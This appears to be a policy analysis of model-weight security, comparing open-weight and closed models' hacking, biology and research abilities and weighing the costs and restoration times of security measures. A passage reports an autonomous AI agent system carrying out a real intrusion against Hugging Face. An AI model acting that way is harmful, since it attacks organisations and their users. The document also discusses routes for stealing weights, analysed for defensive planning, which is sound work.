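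But a distilled model may be a worse copy than it seems. Training on a model's answers to common test questions can raise scores on those tests without passing on the original's other abilities, so the models that Kratsios says "appear" to match may fall short elsewhere. Distillation also takes many queries, which the developer can try to detect and block. Someone who steals the weights has the complete model and can query it without limit.

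If the American measures slow Chinese open-weight developers, private models will stay ahead for longer, and their developers will have to wait longer to justify relaxing security. If the measures also make distillation harder, competitors who depended on it will have more to gain from stealing weights, especially those of models a developer uses only internally, because outsiders cannot query those models at all.

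## What a thief would gain beyond what can be downloaded

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months on general tests and by roughly twice as long at hacking. That gap largely determines how much harm a theft would add (H_stolen − H_open in the formula). But a lag in months is only a rough guide to harm, because two models released three months apart may be equally useful to a criminal, or only the newer one may be able to break into a company's network unaided.

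### How people measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each major open-weight model lagged behind closed models. The lag runs from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on this index. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The highest-scoring closed model was then Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has shown no clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130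 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The research group Epoch AI gets a similar result from its own general index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models are further behind on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks, on which the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

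Some of the difference comes from timing, since Lee and Barry published before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released, and some comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on eight whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on leaked answers, and either can raise its score without making it much more useful to an attacker.

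These estimates also leave out unreleased models, which a thief might want most. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The published lags are therefore closer to a minimum for theft. If a developer finishes a model two months before releasing it, someone who steals it the day it is finished gets a five-month lead over open-weight models instead of a three-month one.

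### Where an average hides a gap

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared the strongest open-weight model of June 2026 with several closed ones, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. CAISI turned off the closed models' external filters so that refusals would not lower their scores. These are some of the results from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

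| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 |

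The two models are only 2 points apart on average across CAISI's five science and mathematics tests, but both score so close to the maximum on most of these tests that a real lead would barely show. On ExploitBench the gap is 36 points. A developer that relied on a general score could easily have called the models equivalent, even though a thief who took the closed one would have gained a much greater ability to hack.

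Even a score for hacking alone can hide whether a model is able to complete an attack. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and awards partial credit for each stage of an attack, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 earned 32 percent of the credit but completed the last stage for none of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models completed it for 20 flaws on average, and *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives their average score as 76.2 percent.

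### Tests of hacking ability

The older open-weight models were further behind on some tests than on others, so whether one appeared to match Claude Opus 4 depended on the benchmark. In late 2025 CAISI compared several of them on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in web applications. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss 42.2 and DeepSeek V3.1 36.7, against 65.6 for GPT-5 and 66.7 for Opus 4. On Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, gpt-oss scored 49.5, slightly above Opus 4's 46.9 but well below GPT-5's 73.5.

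AISI used two kinds of test to estimate the lag in July 2026. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

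The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and stalled around step 11. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

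Within weeks, Kimi K3 did better. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Real networks may be harder, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

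Open-weight models have probably reached the level of hacking ability at which OpenAI began to call for stronger protection, at least on short tasks, though no evaluator has announced that one crossed a closed developer's security threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for that protection, as a precaution and without proof that the model was that capable. GLM-5.2 then equalled it on AISI's short tasks. OpenAI's later models may still be more capable than any model that can be downloaded.

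### Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it saw a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to turn them into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines these two skills separately, since a thief already good at one might need the model only for the other.

To measure how well models build attacks, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some early comparisons rated the two models equal, partly because they used an older version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber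 capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and another range that no model had completed before in three of ten.

Epoch was much less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Stealing the model in April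 would therefore have helped a thief more with building attacks than with finding flaws.

The best downloadable models at the time were far behind closed models at hacking. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32, against 65.6 for Mythos Preview. The gap was smaller on Artificial Analysis' general index. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) puts Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 at the end of April, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52, and the closed leader, GPT-5.5, at 60.

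Stronger open-weight models then came out almost monthly: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. This was premature for building attacks, since a CAISI report published two weeks later found the large gap on ExploitBench. The claim was more accurate for finding flaws, and by autumn it was becoming true for building attacks as well.

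In October, Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and that a new version solved 90.5 percent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release, and that the published model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7 percent. All four figures are multiples of one twenty-first, so the test may have had as few as 21 tasks, and the removal may have reduced the number solved by only two. Someone who fine-tuned the downloaded model on hacking material might enable it to solve those two as well.

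Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new ranges with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that neither model completed the hardest range, so the result there doesn't indicate which is better at the most difficult attacks. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. A model with roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic restricted on 7 April was therefore free to download on 4 November, just under seven months later.

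For those seven months, strict security for Mythos Preview kept criminals from getting a skill they could not get elsewhere. Since November, it has protected much less in this domain. Strict security for Anthropic's newest models still protects more, because the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held as both improved, according to AISI.

Open-weight models with the same capabilities are also dangerous themselves. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Criminals can do this without stealing any model, so it raises H_open and reduces what a theft would add.

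### Biological weapons

There is less evidence on biology, and it is harder to interpret. Most public tests measure what a model knows, and the best models already score close to the maximum on some of them. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has published results for models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures. Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical know-how that people usually learn in a laboratory. Frontier models score higher than human experts on SecureBio's tests and are still improving.

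On a similar test in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's leading closed model. More recently, the non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on biology, but measured only how often it answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so its results don't help compare the models' abilities.

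Two developers have compared their models with what was already public or assessed what an open release would add. Meta tested its Code World Model on biological and chemical knowledge and on designing and troubleshooting experiments before judging it safe to publish. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that an open release was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe, whether from low-skilled people with medium-impact weapons or from experts with worse ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes further by including a trial of how much the model helps people. Beam, a language model from November 2026, did no more than a comparable open model to increase the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity. A thief would therefore gain almost nothing in biology from Beam beyond what an open model already offers.

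None of this establishes that an open-weight model has crossed the threshold at which Anthropic or OpenAI tightens security for biological risk. In 2025, OpenAI tried fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm, and the model stayed below the company's threshold. Still, at least one open-weight model probably contains as much biological knowledge as Claude Opus 4, one of the first strictly protected models, unless open-weight developers have removed a lot of biology from their training data. Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, about a year and a half before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and the longest lag in the estimates above is ten months. However, Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

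The newest closed models may have a lead again. SecureBio tested a model that its developer had not yet released, and it scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any model SecureBio had tested before. A thief working for the developer could have taken the model before anyone outside knew how good it was. It is uncertain how much more a higher-scoring model would help someone do the laboratory work, since answering questions about an experiment is easier than making it succeed.

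### Long tasks and AI research

The best public evidence on autonomous work comes from measuring how long a task a model can finish. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 this was about 12 hours. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds that open-weight models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any moment the best of them can handle tasks about

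2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. A 7-hour task for the open-weight model corresponds to about 12 hours for the closed one.

Mozilla also finds a shorter doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. But the general lag gives little reason to expect this, because it was about as long when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released as when Llama 3.1 was released two years earlier.

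AI research consists of long tasks, so an open-weight model that can finish an afternoon's programming is a poor substitute for one that can run a week of experiments, even if the two score alike on short questions. In CAISI's July comparison, Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench, where a model has to rebuild a whole software tool and pass hidden tests. No public test compares open-weight models with the ones developers use internally for research, and theft of those internal models would worry Google and Anthropic most.

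### What it costs to run a stolen model

Someone who steals a model still has to run it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this could make weights less worth stealing. Developers had begun to improve results by running a model for longer on each problem, instead of only training larger models. If most of a model's ability comes from this extra computing, a thief who has the weights must still pay for that computing on every task. Ord thought that both open-weight releases and weight security would then matter less.

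Ord also considered the possibility that developers spend the extra computing during training, by having a model work through many problems and training it on the attempts that succeed. The gains are then in the weights, so a thief gets them without having to do that computing.

Later models fit the second possibility better. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and mainly added much more training by trial and error. Its score on Moonshot's exploit test rose from 33.3 to 81 percent, even after Moonshot removed the hacking data. Anyone who downloads the model gets that improvement without paying for the training.

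The running costs of a single attack have also turned out to be low. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens on an attempt at The Last Ones. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. At the running costs RAND estimated in 2024, the same attempt would have cost up to $500, which is still much less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

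The equipment is a bigger obstacle than the price per token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2.8 terabytes if each takes up one byte. A thief would need around 20 high-end AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to load a model this size. Renting three servers with eight chips each would cost $72 an hour, assuming $3 per chip per hour, or about $630,000 a year.

A lone attacker would struggle to pay for or set up the hardware to run a stolen model, and has better options. Hosting companies run the large open-weight models and sell access by the token, so their customers share the cost of the chips. No reputable host would offer a stolen model. People who want to work only on their own computers can use smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models running on consumer hardware were within a year of the frontier. Attackers like these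 gain little from a theft unless the thief publishes the weights and somebody else makes them easy to run.

Ord's argument gives very little reassurance about criminal groups and companies. The attacker described in the European Code, who has up to €1 million, could afford the three servers, and could rent them for a few days instead of a year. An attack that earns millions would repay the cost many times over.

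A shortage of computing power would most limit a state that wants to automate AI research, because that use needs thousands of copies running for months. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 copies of its research model. A thief with a tenth of the computing power could run 1,000. This limit is one reason why restrictions on chips and protection of weights support each other. But a thousand skilled artificial researchers would still be a large gain for a country that had none, and each copy would work as fast as the developer's if the thief had similar chips.

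High running costs apply to downloaded models as well as stolen ones. If a task needs $10,000 of computing whether the model is stolen or open, few people can do it with either one. The cost lowers both H_stolen and H_open, and the difference between them shrinks but doesn't disappear.

### The evidence by domain

How much a thief would gain in December 2026 depends on the domain and on the age of the stolen model.

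| Domain | Best open-weight model against the newest closed models | Against closed models from the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Nearly matched on knowledge; little evidence on laboratory work | Probably matched on knowledge |
| Chemistry | Unclear | Unclear |
| Finding software flaws | Probably nearly matched | Probably matched |
| Building attacks and breaking into networks | Closed models clearly ahead, by roughly five to seven months | Matched on three of AISI's ranges |
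| Long software tasks and AI research | Closed models clearly ahead, and internal ones probably further | Nearly matched; the models differ most on tasks longer than about eight hours |

It is unclear how much a thief would gain in chemistry because the public evidence is so limited. The Beam report's chemical test uses multiple-choice questions, and the report warns that a higher score doesn't demonstrate an ability to make weapons.

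For a leading developer's current model (middle column), the case for relaxing protection fails on hacking and AI research, whatever is true of biology. The case is stronger in the right-hand column. In April, Mythos Preview was the most dangerous hacking model anyone had announced, but by November stealing it would have added little to a thief's hacking ability. For models from 2025, the gain is probably close to zero in every domain that anyone has measured well.

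## What strict security costs and whether it can be rebuilt

The benefit of strict security depends on how much it lowers the chance of theft and on what a thief would gain. A developer deciding whether to relax its security also needs to know how much it would save and how long it would take to restore strict security later. There is less evidence on these points than on what models can do, because companies keep most details of their security private.

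### What the theft record can show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. The earlier leaks at Meta and Mistral became known because somebody put the weights online, which a spy agency would not do.

Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most attacks by states are never detected. He points out that most of the targets named in leaked US National Security Agency records do not appear in public disclosures. In February 2024 he guessed that a state had already stolen a model's weights.

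A simple formula shows how much the lack of known cases can tell us. Let p be the yearly chance that someone steals one company's weights, d the chance that the public finds out, and n the number of companies multiplied by the number of years. The chance of hearing about no thefts at all is

(1 − pd)ⁿ.

Suppose five companies operate for two years, so n is 10. With the yearly chances of theft from the earlier worked example and invented values for d, the chances of hearing nothing are as follows.

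| Kind of thief | Weak security (p = 10%) | Strong security (p = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights (d = 90%) | 39% | 83% |
| Keeps the weights secret (d = 10%) | 90% | 98% |

Two years without a publicly known theft are therefore some evidence that thefts by people who publish what they take are rare. We can infer almost nothing about theft by spies, because the public probably wouldn't hear of it under either level of security. Nor can we conclude that security prevented thefts, since thieves may not have tried very hard.

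Thefts from other well-protected organisations suggest that attackers can get in through contractors or by deceiving people. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers got plans for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors. He also describes how the hacking group Lapsus$ used deception, rather than secret software flaws, to steal source code and the login details of 71,000 employees from the chip company Nvidia.

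Estimates of how much each security level helps are based on expert judgement. RAND asked its experts how feasible each method of attack was for each class of attacker, and most commented on fewer than half of the methods. The published scores are rough averages of their answers.

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of getting through each layer would have a 9 percent chance of getting through all of them at SL3, 0.8 percent at SL4 and less than 0.01 percent at SL5. Real layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because one administrator's stolen login might open several. RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. An attacker who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server could bypass all eight layers.

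Few developers seem to be far up this scale. Ladish put most of them between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry project on SL5, estimated in the talk *Security* that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The *Financial Times* reported that later security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If these estimates are right, today's strict security mainly reduces theft by criminals and insiders, and relaxing it would make little difference to the most capable states, which could probably steal the weights already.

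### How AI changes the odds

RAND's security levels depend on what attackers can do, so a company can fall to a lower level without changing anything. The SL4 measures assume an attacker who knows of many software flaws that nobody else has found. Until recently, only states and a few well-funded groups could find or buy many such flaws. As AI makes them easier to find, criminal groups may begin to resemble the attackers that SL4 was designed for.

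An incident in 2026 showed that AI agents can carry out a real intrusion. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, said that an autonomous agent system had attacked it from start to finish. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI then said its models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. An attacker no longer needs a skilled person at every step, though the incident does not show how often such agents would succeed against a company guarding its most valuable weights.

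Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws first. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because defenders often have to evaluate a new tool, get approval for it and coordinate its use across many systems.

It is unclear whether this makes strict security more or less valuable. In the worked example, strict security cuts the yearly chance of theft by 8 points, from 10 to 2 percent. If AI doubles both chances, the reduction grows to 16 points and strict security prevents twice as much harm. If AI also helps attackers defeat the strict measures, and the chances become 20 and 15 percent, the reduction is only 5 points, less than the original 8.

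An open-weight model that is good at hacking gives thieves less reason to steal an older private model with the same skill, but it also gives them a better tool for stealing the developer's next model.

### Anthropic's experience with ASL-3

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is the most detailed public account of a security requirement's effects inside a company. Karnofsky, who gives only his own views, reports that the effort to meet ASL-3 came to focus largely on a few measures, above all limits on outgoing data, which slow down anyone copying the weights out.

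Karnofsky still thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, despite his worry that they drew effort away from the "unsexy" side of security.

People at Anthropic also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets this lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. If so, those limits, though the most prominent measure, were not needed to meet the standard as Anthropic defined it from May 2025, and dropping them for an old model might add little risk from the attackers that standard covers.

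Preparing for the next level went worse. Staff understood that ASL-4 and ASL-5 would require protection against state-backed programmes, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that so quickly without a pause or its equivalent, such as offering models only in very limited settings. In practice, the company could either try measures that were unlikely to succeed, or improve its security gradually and hope the requirement did not take effect soon.

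The requirement also put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would have forced it to slow down or stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

In a reply to the post, a critic whom another commenter calls Oli agrees that protection against state hackers was unachievable, and says he had told Anthropic employees so for years. He complains that they dismissed him and said the company was aiming for that protection and would pause if it failed. He thinks this promise also misled people outside the company, because some based their plans for competition with China on the assumption that American developers could keep their weights safe.

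Another commenter asked whether the US government's use of Claude for classified work showed that such protection was possible. Others pointed out that Anthropic also keeps the weights in internet-connected data centres to serve ordinary customers. One estimated that moving everything to servers able to withstand an attack by a state would halt the company's frontier training for months, if not years.

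Karnofsky and Oli therefore disagree much more about Anthropic's honesty and judgement than about security. If they are right about what is achievable, a developer deciding whether to relax its security is choosing between roughly SL3 and something lower, regardless of its policy on state attackers.

### How long the higher levels take to build

In 2024 RAND said only that some of the work for the highest levels might take years. Ladish, citing an interim version of RAND's report, said the SL5 research would take about five years, which would mean finishing around 2029. Nevo later wrote that if US security suddenly depended on protecting the country's AI systems against hostile states, the United States would still be years away from being able to do so. He proposed a two-to-three-year national programme.

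The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has the most specific plan. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months for switching it on, but says that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. That would be too late for the use the standard treats as most important.

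These dates are compatible with Karnofsky's view. The two years he was discussing end in early 2028, which is the earliest the task force hopes developers will have the option.

Chips are one reason for the delay. An AI chip normally has to hold the weights unencrypted while it calculates, so an attacker who controls the computer around it may be able to copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with large models.

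It has since improved but does not yet meet SL5's requirements. The *SL5 Standard* finds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and that commercial products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Manufacturers have to build protections into a chip before its design is final, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation.

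Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security projects and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, which suggests that both still need a lot of work. Common standards are also unfinished. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop by the US standards institute, NIST (2026), lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the task force's additions for SL5, and a government framework for securing AI data centres.

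### What the protection costs

No leading developer seems to have published what it spends on protecting weights, how many people work on it, or how much research time it loses as a result. The few available figures are guesses about the cost of SL5. Ladish guessed that reaching it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, largely as a joint project between government and industry. Neither figure helps much in estimating the cost of SL3, the level developers would more often consider relaxing.

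Staff numbers give a rough idea of what lower security levels cost. Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen by February 2024, when it planned to double the team soon. Assuming each person costs $600,000 a year, a team of 50 would cost $30 million a year, so the $40 million in the worked example is at least plausible for a company of that size.

Slower research could cost far more than salaries. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research and security reduces its research output by 1 percent, the loss is $100 million a year. Nobody has published a good measurement of the slowdown, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures expected to cause it. Some said that weights could be safe only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on outgoing data,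 which some considered very useful and hardly disruptive to legitimate work, while others expected severe disruption for no benefit.

The burden is easier to see at SL5, because the draft standard describes how people would have to work. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside the enclaves that hold the weights, and all code would have to be tested and digitally signed before it ran there. Two authorised people would have to be present in the most secure areas at all times. Data transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted drives if they exceeded the data limit. According to the standard, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

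Thiergart thinks that AI companies would lose too much productivity if they divided information as strictly as secret government programmes do, and that government security clearances take too long. She also doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to a remote site, and says it is an open question whether a company could serve a model to customers at SL5.

Responding to a suspected break-in is expensive too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that shutting systems down to contain an attack wastes computing time, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data. At $3 per chip per hour, a one-day shutdown of 100,000 chips would cost $7.2 million. A company facing that bill might hesitate to shut down its systems, even during a real attack.

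### What can be switched off and on

Relaxing security saves a developer only what it has not yet spent. An approval step takes staff time every day, so dropping it frees that time immediately. Most of the money for a shielded building is spent by the time it opens, so leaving it empty recovers little. Nobody has published restoration times for most measures, so the shorter times below are rough estimates.

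| Measure | Time to restore | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's approval for each use of the weights | Days | Interruptions to daily work |
| A short list of people with access | Days to weeks | Slower research |
| A cap on outgoing data, if the equipment stays in place | Days to weeks | Slower transfers |
| Background checks and interviews | Months | Delays in hiring |
| An experienced security team | A year or more | Salaries |
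| Shielded buildings and isolated networks | Years | Construction |
| Chips designed to protect weights | Years | Design and purchase |
| A supply chain with vetted manufacturers | Years | Inspections and fewer suppliers |

The security measures that are quickest to restore are mostly the ones that slow people down every day, so a developer can relax them and recover much of its lost research time without giving up anything that takes years to replace. Cutting the security team is a harder decision, because the team is expensive to keep but takes a long time to rebuild. Moving its members to protecting the next model keeps their experience in the company but does not reduce the wage bill.

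Even if a developer can restore a security measure quickly, it cannot fully undo the effects of relaxing it. If 300 more people get access to the weights for six months, the developer can remove their access in a day, but any copies they made will still exist. The developer should therefore keep logging access throughout, because logs cost little and without them it could not check later what people had done in that time.

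Relaxing security measures that are slow to restore can leave a developer's next model poorly protected. For example, a company might relax its security because an open-weight model has caught up with its model A, then train a stronger model B on the same systems before the measures are back in place.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | An open-weight model matches A in every dangerous domain. The company drops its approval steps and lets half its security team go |
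| 3 | Training of B begins |
| 5 | Tests of the partly trained B show a large lead in hacking. The company restores approvals within days and starts hiring |
| 7 | Training ends, and staff start using B |
| 9 | The company releases B |
| 16 | An open-weight model matches B at hacking |
| 17 | The security team is back at full strength |

B goes without full protection for 14 months. By the time the team recovers, the lead in hacking that justified hiring it has been gone for a month. If the company had dropped only the approval steps, it could have restored them before month 3 and left no gap in protection.

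The company cannot wait for test results before restoring its security, but it can schedule the work around its planned training date. If training starts in month s and a measure takes r months to restore, that work must begin by month s − r. Training starts in month 3 of the timeline, so work on a measure that takes six months to restore, as SL5 might, would have to begin by month −3, before the company had relaxed anything.

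Six months is also a long time compared with the gap between new models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and its successor in June. A developer releasing models at that pace would have to choose how to protect a model well before knowing much about it.

Nevo and the task force both recommend building the capacity for SL5 early without necessarily using all of it. Nevo argues that doing so does not in itself slow AI progress. A developer can take the same approach when it temporarily relaxes security at levels below SL5, by keeping its buildings, equipment and trained staff and suspending only the restrictions it can restore before the next training run.

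### Running two tiers of protection

A developer can keep a strict tier for its newest models and move old ones to a cheaper tier, instead of relaxing security across the company. The strict tier stays in constant use, so nobody has to rebuild it for the next model. The *SL5 Standard* already allows something similar by letting each organisation decide which models need an enclave. Most research experiments run outside the enclaves, on a wider isolated network.

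Nevo proposes another way to build a strict tier, using small prototype facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. One use would be emergency storage for a model found after training to be too dangerous for ordinary security. The facilities would not protect the weights during training, but they would be available much sooner than a full-scale secure data centre.

Theft from the cheaper tier could not be undone, so it makes sense to keep a model in the strict tier for a few months after open-weight models appear to match it, and to move it to the cheaper tier once further tests confirm the match.

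Moving an old model to the less secure tier can also make a newer, protected model easier to steal. Developers sometimes build a new model by training an old one further, and a thief who already had the old weights would then need to steal only the changes. If those changes fit into a hundredth of the space, they could be stolen in about a day under a cap on outgoing data that makes a one-terabyte model take three months. Before moving an old model, the developer should check whether a protected model is built on it and how little space the difference between them would take up when compressed.

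Running two tiers also costs money, since each needs its own network, login system and maintenance. A large company whose old model has many users could save a lot by freeing those users from strict access rules. A company with 30 employees might find it cheaper to keep everything in the strict tier, or to delete an old model it no longer needs.
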